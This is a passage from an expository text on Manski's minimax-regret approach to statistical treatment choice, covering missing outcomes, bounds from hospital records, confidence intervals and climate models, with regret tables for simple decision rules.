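| 50% | 0.062 | 0.240 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 80% | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 90% | 0.0048 | 0.0098 | 0.0048 | 0.0054 |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Limiting the difference hardly affects the midpoint predictor, because its worst case, in which half of the observed patients recover and either all or none of the missing ones do, already satisfies the limit. The average of the observed outcomes improves greatly, because the limit excludes its worst case, in which everyone in one group recovers and no one in the other does. The computed 0.039 is slightly too low, evidently because the grid of states missed the case where none of the observed 80 per cent recover and all of the missing 20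 per cent do. The average is then 0 and the true rate is 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04.

The midpoint predictor can do worse than the simple average. If 80 per cent of outcomes are observed and 90 per cent of patients recover in both the observed and missing groups, its mean squared error is about 0.007, compared with about 0.001 for the simple average. Its error is larger because, to guard against a possible difference between the groups, it pulls every estimate towards one half.

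Manski's figures also help with planning a survey. With 25 people and an 80 per cent response rate, the midpoint predictor's maximum regret is 0.0184. Quadrupling the sample reduces this to 0.0119. Raising the response rate to 90 per cent with the original 25 people reduces it by almost exactly the same amount.

### Choosing treatments from estimated bounds

Hospital records have a similar gap, because nobody observes how patients would have done on the treatment they didn't receive. Suppose the records cover treatments a and b, outcomes are successes or failures, and the planner assumes nothing about how doctors chose. If the planner can split future patients between the treatments, the minimax-regret share for treatment b is

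z = (share of patients who succeeded on b) + (share who failed on a).

With a random sample of records, the natural plug-in rule uses the same shares, computed from the sample. Manski proved that this rule has the smallest possible maximum regret for any sample size. Expected welfare depends only on the average share the rule gives to treatment b, which equals z in every state.

Strangely, one record is as good as a million under this criterion. A planner with a single record would give everyone b if the recorded patient succeeded on b or failed on a, and would give everyone a otherwise. This rule's maximum regret is 1/4, the same as if the planner knew the whole distribution of recorded outcomes. This is a limitation of the worst-case criterion, because few planners would be indifferent between one record and a million.

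If the planner must give everyone the same treatment and may not toss a coin, a natural rule is to choose b when the sample version of z is above one half. This is the points rule from the section on proofs, which is exactly optimal when a fair coin assigns each trial patient. With hospital records it is only a plug-in rule. Its maximum regret rises with sample size, from about 0.34 with 25 records to 0.40 with 100, and approaches 0.5. This happens because chance variation in a small sample lowers maximum regret as a coin toss would, and that variation shrinks as the sample grows.

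The table compares this points rule with the empirical success rule for 100 records. In the last two columns, each treatment's success rates among those who did and didn't receive it differ by at most 50 percentage points.

| Share who received b | Points rule, no assumption | Empirical success, no assumption | Points rule, limited difference | Empirical success, limited difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
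| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.90 comes from cases like one in which 90 per cent of patients received b, 10 per cent received a, and everyone recovered. The success rates tie, so the planner picks a by default. But a might have failed for every patient who received b, so choosing a could cure only 10 per cent of patients when b would have cured everyone.

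With the limited difference and 70 per cent of patients on b, the empirical success rule does slightly better than the points rule, probably because the points rule comes from bounds that ignore the limit. A planner who believes the limit should build it into the bounds before using them in the rule.

Other assumptions can narrow the bounds much more. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives an example of three doctors with similar patients. Each doctor's records limit a treatment's survival rate to a range: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. But with small samples, the highest estimated lower limit tends to be too high and the lowest estimated upper limit too low. The combined range can then exclude the true rate, so the planner should score the whole procedure before relying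 on it.

### Confidence intervals and rival models

A planner can also treat a confidence interval as if it were certain to contain the true value. Suppose 58 of 100 patients recover on the new treatment, and the old one cures half. The usual 95 per cent interval for the new cure rate runs from about 48.3 to 67.7 per cent. A planner who applies maximin to this interval keeps the old treatment, because the new one might cure only 48.3 per cent. A planner who applies minimax regret adopts the new one, because adopting it can lose at most 1.7 percentage points, while keeping the old one can lose 17.7. If the planner can split patients between the treatments, applying minimax regret means giving the new one to about 91 per cent of them.

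If everyone must get the same treatment, the minimax-regret planner adopts the new one whenever the interval's midpoint is above 0.5. When the interval is centred on the observed cure rate, this is the empirical success rule at any confidence level. For the maximin planner, the confidence level determines how strong the evidence must be, as it does in a conventional test. Manski leaves open how well such rules perform in general, but he expects fixing the confidence level at a conventional value to be as unhelpful as fixing the error rate of a test.

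*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* shows that acting on a confidence set in this way can be a special case of the paper's version of minimax regret, under which the planner has no reason to abandon the plan after seeing the data. This answers the objection that the approach is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that maximum regret over the full state space is low.

Climate policy raises the same choice between one estimate and a range. Several dozen groups run climate models, and researchers usually combine the results into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers want one. In a 2021 study, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

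### Measuring what a simple rule gives up

When the smallest attainable maximum regret is known, the planner can subtract it from the simple rule's maximum regret. The difference is zero for the empirical success rule in a balanced trial of two treatments, and about 0.003 for the sample mean in the earlier problem of estimating a cure rate from 25 patients.

Even when the smallest attainable maximum regret is unknown, a rule's own maximum regret limits how much any other rule could reduce it, because maximum regret cannot fall below zero. With 145 patients per treatment, even a perfect rule could improve on the empirical success rule's worst case by only about one cure per hundred patients. If that is too little to matter, the planner can stop searching.

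This limit is too optimistic when the data leave something important unknown, because even unlimited data would then leave some regret. Manski suggests calculating how well a planner could do if they knew the exact distribution of the data, which is often easier than finding the best rule for a finite sample. Under minimax regret, no rule based on a sample can do better than a planner with that knowledge.

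The earlier trial admits only patients under 65, but half of future patients are older, and their cure rate q is unknown. Suppose the planner knows the younger patients' cure rate p exactly. Adopting the new treatment can then fall short by up to (1 − p)/2, if q is 0, and keeping the old one by up to p/2, if q is 1. Adopting with probability p minimizes the maximum regret, limiting it to p(1 − p)/2. This is 0.125 when p = 0.5, so no rule can have a maximum regret below 0.125, however large the trial.

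A majority rule in a trial of 101 patients has a maximum regret of about 0.20, which is at most 0.075 above the lowest that any rule can achieve. In this case, the planner can tell that the gap is exactly that large, because another rule has a maximum regret of exactly 0.125. That rule adopts the treatment if the first patient recovers and ignores the other 100, so it also adopts with probability p.

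Sometimes the planner only needs to know which of two simple rules is better. Opocher points out that rough bounds can settle this without exact calculation, because a rule whose maximum regret is below some amount is better than one whose maximum regret is at least that amount. With 145 patients per treatment and cure rates that differ by 0.08, the conventional test leads to the worse treatment about 60 per cent of the time, so this state alone shows that its maximum regret is at least 0.048. The Hoeffding bound shows that the empirical success rule's maximum regret is at most 0.036, which is smaller than the test's.

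Many theoretical papers prove only that a rule is "rate-optimal", meaning that no rule's maximum regret shrinks at a faster rate as the sample grows. Rate-optimality is useful for ruling out methods that learn slowly, but it is a poor guide to how well a rule performs at a given sample size. In large balanced trials, the maximum regret is about 0.12/√n for the empirical success rule and about 0.59/√n for the 5 per cent test. Both rules are rate-optimal, but the test's maximum regret is about five times as large.
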